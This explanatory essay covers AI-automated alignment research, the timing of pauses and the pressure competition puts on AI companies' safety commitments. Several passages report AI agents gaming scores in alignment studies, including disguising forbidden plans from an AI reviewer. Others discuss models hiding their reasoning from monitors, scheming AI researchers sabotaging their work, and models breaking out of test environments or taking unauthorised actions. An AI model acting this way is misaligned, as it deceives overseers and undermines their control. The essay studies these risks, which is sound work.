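In another trial, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, as would have to happen if each generation of AI were to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for 60 hours of work, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

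In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

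In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. This may not last. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

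### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 add

Fixing a measurable fault in a small model is very different from developing the deep theory that Soares thinks takes decades. The AI proofs of 2026 are a better test of his view. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, even though its formula closely resembles that of the easily computed determinant.

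A day later, OpenAI released a proof that settled how fast anyone can multiply large matrices, another question researchers had worked on for decades. In October, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation without human input.

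These results are strong evidence against the idea that deep theory takes a fixed minimum amount of time. In early 2026, someone judging VP ≠ VNP by its history might have expected it to need decades more work. Einstein's and Grothendieck's ideas may likewise have taken decades more because of the speed of human thought than because of anything about the ideas.

But the AI systems started from what mathematicians had learned in more than 40 years, including a precise statement of the problem. Soares expects the slow part of alignment to be finding the right concepts, which researchers would need before they could write such a statement. Nobody has a formula for "this system will not deceive its overseers" that experts agree captures what they mean. The proofs are also a selection of successes, and P versus NP itself was still open in early December.

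Mathematicians could also trust the new results quickly because the proofs came with versions that the computer program Lean can check line by line. This mattered because some answers were surprising. Many researchers had expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to be 2, but it turned out to be 9/4. If an AI researcher reported that a trusted alignment method would fail on stronger systems, experts without a proof checker might argue about it for years.

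### Carlsmith on checking alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this difficulty in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge them. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary experimental science needs more judgement, but others can test its predictions, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. People can judge what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His main example is philosophy, where disagreements tend to last.

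He thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, so AI systems should take it over about as well as they take over biology or physics. Other parts are conceptual, such as working out how a future system might go wrong or judging whether the overall argument for its safety holds. Soares's slow theoretical work is mostly of this kind. The AI researchers have therefore had their clearest successes in the areas least likely to need decades of work.

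People judge a colleague's research partly by knowing the colleague, and they usually have good reason to think that a human researcher is trying to find the truth. They have less reason to think this of an AI. An AI trained to please its evaluators might exploit flaws in the test, tell them what they already believe, or produce a theory that nobody knows how to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI researchers could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then release a misaligned system because they believe it is safe.

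The problem is worse if the AI researchers are scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue power for their own ends. They could plant errors in their work or hold back their best ideas. People could try to judge how far to trust them by testing them on tasks with known answers, but a scheming AI could behave well on exactly those tasks. Safe alignment research would then depend on AI systems that somebody had already aligned.

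Carlsmith thinks there is a way around this. The AI researchers only need to match the best human experts, and people can check work at that level more easily than the work of a superintelligence. Developers could automate experimental research first, then do a huge amount of it to improve the tools for judging other kinds of research. For example, AI researchers could test which methods of AI-assisted review catch hidden errors, or learn to detect scheming from a model's internal activity. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher will not require a major conceptual advance. He adds that companies building more capable AI have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems, because they also need to check their AI's work.

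The April study is directly relevant to this plan because a general method for training strong models under weak supervision would help people supervise research they cannot fully check. The agents nearly solved a small version of that problem, but their method produced no measurable improvement in production. The plan therefore has some promising early results but has not yet been shown to work at the scale where it would matter.

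Among the ways to fail, Carlsmith lists having trustworthy AI researchers but not giving them enough time or chips to finish. He therefore still wants developers to hold back on capabilities. Joe Benton, who co-wrote the April study and left Anthropic in August 2026, also hasn't concluded that automation removes the need for time. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he writes that the world needs much more preparation.

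### The interpretability team's change of plan

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, and for years some of them tried to explain it fully. In a 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works before models became overwhelmingly powerful. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from this goal over the past year. The team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new basic research on how models think.

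Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, so reading their output catches fewer problems and monitors have to look at internal activity instead. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why.

One would expect this of researchers who believe they have little time and have incidents to investigate now. A slowdown would revive long research programmes only if researchers believed it would last.

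The change is weaker evidence about how long a full explanation would take. The team had found one difficult to reach, so disappointing progress may have contributed to the change as much as the deadline did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. Waiting can also be sensible if AI systems will soon be able to do the same work much faster.

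Not everyone has given up on the larger goal. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that networks are far easier to understand than most people thought. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model had a clear meaning, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and suggests using large numbers of AI agents to test explanations of how networks work. If he is right, a programme that was expected to take a long time may be fairly short, and Anthropic's team may have left it too early.

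### What a month of delay is worth

AI researchers can make a month of delay more valuable, because they get more done in it, or less valuable, because they may already have finished the research. The table assumes, as before, that the serial work is equally likely to take anything from zero to 50 human years. It shows the chance of finishing before dangerous systems arrive, and how much each extra month of delay raises that chance.

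| Who does the work | Longest it could take | Chance of finishing in 1 year | Chance of finishing in 5 years | Gain from each extra month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 years | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| AI at 30 times human speed, a fifth must wait | 11 years | 9% | 44% | 0.7 points |
| AI at 30 times human speed, nothing must wait | 20 months | 60% | 100% | 5 points until month 20, then nothing |

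In the middle row, AI labour makes each month of delay more than four times as valuable as with people alone. In the bottom row, each month is worth far more still, but only for the first 20 months, because the work is then done. AI researchers therefore remove the need for calendar time only if they are fast, almost nothing has to wait for people or experiments, and dangerous systems are not already very close.

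AI researchers may also bring those systems closer, because they work on capabilities too. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If AI labour cut the time available from five years to one, the chance of finishing in the middle row would fall from 44% to 9%, slightly below the 10% that people alone would have had in five years. Slowing capabilities research without taking chips away from the AIs working on alignment would prevent much of this loss.

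The table also assumes that finished work is correct. If people have to check it themselves, faster AI researchers give them more to check, and a delay is valuable partly because it gives them time to do so. The agents in the August study already produced far more methods than people could rerun. On present evidence, the middle row looks the most realistic. AI can already speed up a great deal of alignment research, but people still have to choose the tests, catch cheating and decide whether a result would hold for a stronger system. As long as people have to do this work, AI labour makes a month of delay more valuable.

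## At what stage of AI capability extra time is worth most

A month of delay can be more valuable when AI systems can do research, so its timing matters. Suppose a single project can delay superintelligence by 24 months in total and must choose at which stages of capability to use them.

A month is worth more if the models of the time resemble the dangerous ones, because more of what researchers learn will carry over. It is also worth more if AI can do much of the research. Both advantages grow as AI improves, but so does the danger of having such models around, since spies might steal them, criminals might misuse them, or the models might escape. Outsiders are approaching the whole time as well, and a project that saves its months for later may find that somebody else has already built the dangerous system. As a rough formula:

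value of a month = relevance × research output − risk of holding the models − risk from outsiders

AI capability can be divided into three stages. In the early stage, people do most alignment research. In the middle stage, AI systems do most of it, and people can still keep them under control. In the late stage, AI is close to superintelligence and may be able to escape or sabotage the research. In December 2026 the frontier is probably near the end of the early stage, because AI systems doing research still need people to choose the tests and catch cheating.

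### Stopping now

The simplest plan is to halt frontier development today. Current models are less dangerous than later ones would be, and inspectors could enforce a halt without judging which new systems are safe. If governments wait until they are convinced of the danger, they may no longer be able to do much about it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points to the spread of AI hardware, further algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as ways they could lose that power. Carlsmith, in an essay on what he calls capability restraint, adds that AI may lower the barriers to biological attacks faster than defences improve, which would be a reason to stop earlier.

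Whether an early stop is worthwhile depends on how people would use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use it to make humans more intelligent, which doesn't require stronger AI models. But Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. On this plan, 24 months would achieve little at any stage, and a halt of several decades would be much safer while AI is weak than once it is strong. The AI Futures Project considers a long halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

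If the project has only 24 months, though, an immediate halt would use all of them to study the systems least like the dangerous ones. It would also prevent researchers from learning at what level of capability the danger begins.

### Slowing down while AI is useful and still under control

Carlsmith prefers a check at every new level of capability. A developer would have to show that its next system is safe enough, and an outside body would approve or refuse it. The standard could change over time, for instance if groups not bound by it were catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes.

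He wants the time mainly for automated alignment research, which favours the middle stage. He also expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable, since researchers solve the easiest problems first. These are the years that a large coalition could most plausibly secure by controlling chips. He is much less confident that the coalition could hold for decades, because governments would struggle to verify that nobody was secretly improving AI methods.

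The AI Futures Project also favours this stage. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing should start around the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI, a milestone they call Automated Coder. A slowdown after that gives people more time with AI systems smart enough to help with alignment and governance.

Repeated approval creates a security problem that a complete halt avoids. To judge whether the next American system is safe, inspectors may need to see how it works. If some of them are Chinese, the United States will assume that its methods reach Beijing, where a hidden project could use them. Carlsmith considers this a significant barrier to cooperation between rivals. A single project would reduce the problem because its members would share the methods anyway, but hidden projects would remain a risk.

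### Waiting until the system exists

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for saving the extra time until superintelligence is almost built. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so during each year of delay people would die whom it might have saved. Waiting therefore makes sense only while safety work reduces the risk quickly enough to outweigh those deaths.

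His basic model assumes that people die at a rate m of 2.5% a year now and at a rate n of about 0.07% after a successful launch. If the chance of catastrophe at launch starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a best delay of about nine years. At 50% a year the best delay is about four years, and at 90% it is less than two, because the work is soon done. At 1% a year it is best under the model to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

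Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, so he assumes moderate progress. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for a few weeks or months and then fast progress for about a year. After that, progress returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years and eventually becomes very slow. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once AGI is ready but before deploying it widely. In some of them it is also best to hurry towards AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

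The windfall is an assumption, though a plausible one. A more serious weakness is that the basic model allows a catastrophe only at launch, so a finished system does no harm of its own while it waits in the laboratory. That looks too optimistic after two of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026. Bostrom does consider a version in which people die at twice the normal rate during the wait, which makes the best pause somewhat shorter.

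Carlsmith also objects to Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, which Bostrom derives from an average of 40 remaining years of life. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Most people are not close to death, so the lower rate is a better estimate of deaths during a short delay. With that rate, the formula gives a delay of about 20 years instead of nine. That is too long, because people would age in the meantime.

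The larger disagreement is about future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he left out how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. Carlsmith thinks that future people should count for a great deal. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. On his figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and one percentage point, which he thinks researchers could easily achieve for at least a few years. He agrees with Bostrom, however, that a rule that kept AI on hold until someone proved it safe could cause more deaths than it prevented.

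Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed before AGI, and that advice would be the most dangerous to follow if the pause afterwards never came. A company in a close race could easily rush to AGI and then fail to slow down.

### How a pause can bring faster progress later

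Bostrom also warns that a pause could let chips and ideas build up unused. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, examines this overhang problem in detail, focusing on a "critical window", the range of capability just short of serious danger in which preparation does the most good. Suppose the window would normally last 12 months, and a six-month pause on large training runs ends long before it opens. If progress then resumes at its old speed, the window opens six months later but still lasts 12 months.

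Overhang can make the outcome worse than that:

1. During the pause, factories keep making better chips, and researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments.
2. The gap widens between the strongest model that developers may train and the strongest they could train.
3. When the pause ends, the same money pays for a much more capable model. Investors expect better returns, so they may offer more money too.
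4. AI improves faster than it would have without the pause, until developers have used up the stored chips and ideas.

Suppose the pause begins six months before the window would have opened, and developers catch up in the six months after the pause ends. They move at twice the normal speed while catching up, so they reach the window only three months late and leave it on the original date. The window lasts nine months instead of 12. If the window had been a year away when the pause began, developers would have caught up by the time they reached it, and it would have lasted the full 12 months.

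Complete catch-up is probably unrealistic. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares it with the opposite model, in which progress resumes at its old rate, and places the truth somewhere in between. One way to judge is to ask how good GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of its size in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, developers mainly lacked chips and could catch up quickly. But developers also learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and new models bring in revenue, investors and talented staff and speed up research. An early stop interrupts all of this. Wolajacy worries that investment would be hard to restart, but that difficulty would also limit how quickly developers could catch up.

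*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* concludes that there are none. That is mildly reassuring, but there may be no comparable historical case where governments held back a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper.

The argument about investment is also weaker if a pause lets companies keep selling their existing models, because they will still have income and a good reason to buy chips. Halting the growth of the chip stock too would prevent more of the overhang, but at a much higher economic cost. A sudden jump would happen only if the limits ended suddenly, so a government can reduce the danger by lifting them gradually.

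Even while the limits hold, overhang makes them harder to enforce. As felipecalerof points out, breaking the rules gets cheaper every year and gives the violator a larger advantage. Letting capability rise slowly uses up some of the stored chips and ideas, which is one reason to prefer a slowdown to a complete stop.

### Where each measure puts its delay

Two measures can cause the same total delay but at very different stages. Suppose the early, middle and late stages would last 24, nine and three months at full speed. A constant cap on research compute that cuts the speed to 60% would make each stage two thirds longer, adding 16 months to the early stage, six to the middle and only two to the late stage. The AI Futures Project calls this distribution of delay the opposite of what it wants.

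A waiting period, by contrast, causes the most delay once AI does most of the research. In one version the group suggests, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. When AI is doing most of the research, a model that old may be several generations behind.

| Measure | Where most of the delay falls | What builds up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
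| One pause on large training runs | Wherever AI happens to be when the pause starts | Chips and better methods |
| Constant cap on research compute | Early stage, because it lasts longest | Mainly chips |
| Waiting period | Middle and late stages | Newer models that researchers may not yet use |

A training pause also leaves most research running, since final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute by felipecalerof's estimate. The essay instead recommends a cap on all research compute that rises over time, a tax on the compute companies use below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs as a safeguard. Regulators could then tighten the cap as AI approached the critical window and loosen it when researchers ran out of useful work at that level.

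The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a limit such as 1% a month. The delay would fall wherever the assessors saw the most danger. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have to withdraw the model, while one with good evidence of safety could go ahead. This is the best targeted of the measures but also the easiest to corrupt, because it depends on the assessors' judgement and companies would press them for low estimates.

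### Plan A's long stay below superintelligence

Under Plan A, AI improves slowly after the 2029 deal between the United States and China, reaching the Top-Expert-Dominating level in the mid-2030s. The plan pauses there, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, so AI spends roughly half of the preceding ten years at or near that level.

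A pause at the expert level suits researchers who want very capable assistants and enough time to check their work. But society would keep changing during the pause. The number of AI workers would double once or twice a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, and payments to citizens would replace lost wages. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI were frozen at today's level, it would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. A government would face far more pressure to end a pause at the expert level, from people who disliked the upheaval and from people who wanted more benefits.

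The plan also has to allow for the deal breaking down. If the chance of collapse were 10% a year, the deal would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten, so a month of research planned for the tenth year would be worth about a third as much as it seemed. This favours reaching useful AI fairly soon and doing the most important research first. An early halt would leave little of that research finished if the deal collapsed after three years. The plan's critics would answer that the halt had at least kept more dangerous systems out of everyone's hands during that time.

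### Dividing 24 months

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the weights, assuming no outsider can finish a dangerous system during the delay. One unit is the output of a month of alignment research at today's speed, if all of it carried over to the dangerous system.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Research output | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Benefit of a month | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
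| Risk of holding the models for a month | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Net value of a month | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Researchers use up the easy problems, so the monthly benefit halves after the first 12 added months at any stage, while the monthly risk stays the same. The next table gives the total value of six plans. In its last column, only the weight for monthly risk in the late stage is different. It is 6 instead of 4, as it might be if the project had poor security.

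| Months added (early / middle / late) | Late risk 4 | Late risk 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 / 0 / 0 (stop now) | 9 | 9 |
| 0 / 24 / 0 (middle only) | 42 | 42 |
| 0 / 0 / 24 (wait for the end) | 12 | −36 |
| 8 / 8 / 8 (equal shares) | 40 | 24 |
| 0 / 12 / 12 (middle and late) | 54 | 30 |
| 16 / 6 / 2 (constant cap) | 26 | 22 |

With the first set of weights, the project should divide its time between the middle and late stages. With the higher risk, it should spend all its time in the middle stage, and waiting for the end is much worse than no delay. If the late risk were only 1, as it might be with excellent security, waiting for the end would score 84 and come second. Better security therefore protects the project from theft and also lets it use its time later, when each month achieves more.

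Stopping now looks poor in both columns, but that result depends on AI being good at alignment research. Suppose AI in the middle stage added nothing to what people can do today, which is close to what MIRI would expect for the conceptual work. Research output in that stage would fall from 4 to 1, and the middle-only plan would score 1.5. If the late risk were also 6, stopping now would be the best of the six. But overhang counts against stopping now. If the halt later shortened the late stage by six months, each worth 2, the project would lose 12 and gain only 9.

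### Nobody can see exactly where the danger begins

A project could follow such a plan only if it knew which stage it had reached. Companies may disagree about whether they have fully automated software engineering, and by the time everyone agrees that they have, AI may have passed a more dangerous milestone. Governments may also change their minds while they wait.

Safety tests would help, but they are unlikely to mark the boundary clearly. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with the same probability as it would cause a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass three such tests in a row about half the time, if nobody changed it between tests. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom therefore recommends a policy that responds to each new test result rather than a date fixed in advance.

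In the example, the plan for the middle and late stages scores 54 if the project starts in time. A constant cap scores 26, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising which stage AI has reached. If a missed start means no delay at all, the first plan has the higher expected score only if the project has more than a 48% chance of starting in time.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes long before any visible danger, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A mild limit is less likely than a full stop to provoke this reaction, and it also gives officials practice in measuring compute and capability and sets a precedent for stricter rules.

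Mild limits could also make rivals more willing to hold back. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. The country does better by rushing if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Two governments that both believe these numbers can therefore hold back without either wanting to rush, as long as each expects the other to keep holding back. A limit that inspectors can already see is better evidence of that restraint than a promise about the future. The reasoning fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

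Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing would do good today, but all of them would try a moderate version now so that governments can tighten it later. Governments would also need evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, because a company may reach Automated Coder internally months before releasing anything that shows it.

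## Evidence that competition has cut safety work short

Slowing or ending the race would help safety most if rivalry is what keeps developers from being careful. Game theory gives a reason to expect that rivalry has this effect, and the companies' policies, promises and release dates since 2023 offer some evidence.

### How a race can make every team less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

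score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in skill, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

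s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams, n, rises because a team with many rivals seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the other teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, with s equal to that lead divided by e. The table applies the paper's formulas with e = 1.

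| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations.

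They also find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. That is a reason against publishing measurements of models' progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in November 2026 to help developers agree on standards. But the formulas describe teams that make no agreements, and nobody could enforce a common pace without such measurements.

The model can't show that a single project would be careful, because it assumes that teams skip precautions only to gain speed. Under that assumption, a team without rivals has no reason to skip any. But NASA launched Challenger in 1986 against engineers' advice, even though it had no rival to beat.

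The later paper *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which rivalry does harm only under some conditions. Teams choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is f times as fast but carries a probability p that the team loses everything it has gained. In a short race between two teams, both do better working safely once p is above 1 − 1/f, but unsafe work keeps spreading until p is above 1 − 1/(3f). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, rivalry is harmful only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range the extra speed is worth the risk, and above it teams choose safe work anyway. In a long race, teams may even be more cautious than is best for them as a group.

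Han and colleagues count only the teams' gains and losses, but an AI disaster would also harm everyone else. If those losses were included, unsafe work would do more harm than good at a much lower risk than 33%, and competition would be harmful over a wider range of risks.

### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

The best evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments is the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives competition as the reason for weakening one. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues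 that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
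|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

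In the appendix, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most. It also doesn't define a "significant lead". Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy again in July.

Competition was only one reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching a danger threshold under the old policy could have forced a very costly response, even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

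The revision made Anthropic less willing to stop alone, but it also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

OpenAI had adopted a similar escape clause in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that under the revised framework, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.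 The escape clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ever relaxed them for this reason.

A company that refuses a customer on safety grounds may lose the business to a rival. In early 2026, the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think its agreement gives the military too much freedom. The dispute was about how a customer may use AI, so it is little evidence of whether either company aligned its models less carefully.

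### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

OpenAI's broken promise of compute to its Superalignment team is more direct evidence about alignment research. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never given it anything near 20%.

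Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's stock of chips had grown 3.3-fold a year, as the world's did, 20% of the 2023 stock would have been less than 2% of the total two years later.

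The case is strong evidence that a company short of chips can leave too few for alignment research, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. ChatGPT had become very popular, and OpenAI needed chips to serve its users whether or not Google was catching up. Sutskever had also voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which probably hurt his team's requests after Altman returned. Competition may still have made the shortage worse, because a company that cannot serve its users may lose them to a rival.

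### Shorter testing and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The Financial Times's eight sources described less thorough tests with fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

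Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same article, so they do not confirm one another. The article's eight sources are still enough to take the claim seriously. The reason for the change is less certain. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and many of its 2025 models improved less on their predecessors than GPT-4 had. But a current tester called the shorter schedule reckless, which suggests that better tools had not fully made up for the lost time.

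A company could shorten its testing and still expand its alignment research. Testers look for faults in one finished model so that the company can decide whether to release it. Alignment researchers look for methods that would prevent such faults, and they may work on problems that no current model has. However, shorter tests do reduce what researchers learn about each new model, and they give the company less time to act on bad results.

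Late or missing safety documents are even weaker evidence, because a company may have done the safety work and been slow to write it up. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its model card until August. In each case, outsiders could not judge the safety work at release.

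### What the companies held back in 2026

Developers can slow down during a race, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. The same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When OpenAI announced Astra's broad release in September, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

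Anthropic paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back.

These steps followed visible accidents. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader change in how the companies thought about safety. The accidents apparently made them more careful even though the race continued. But some models go unreleased for reasons other than safety. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger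 model it called Model 2, but described it as one of many versions it trains in routine research.

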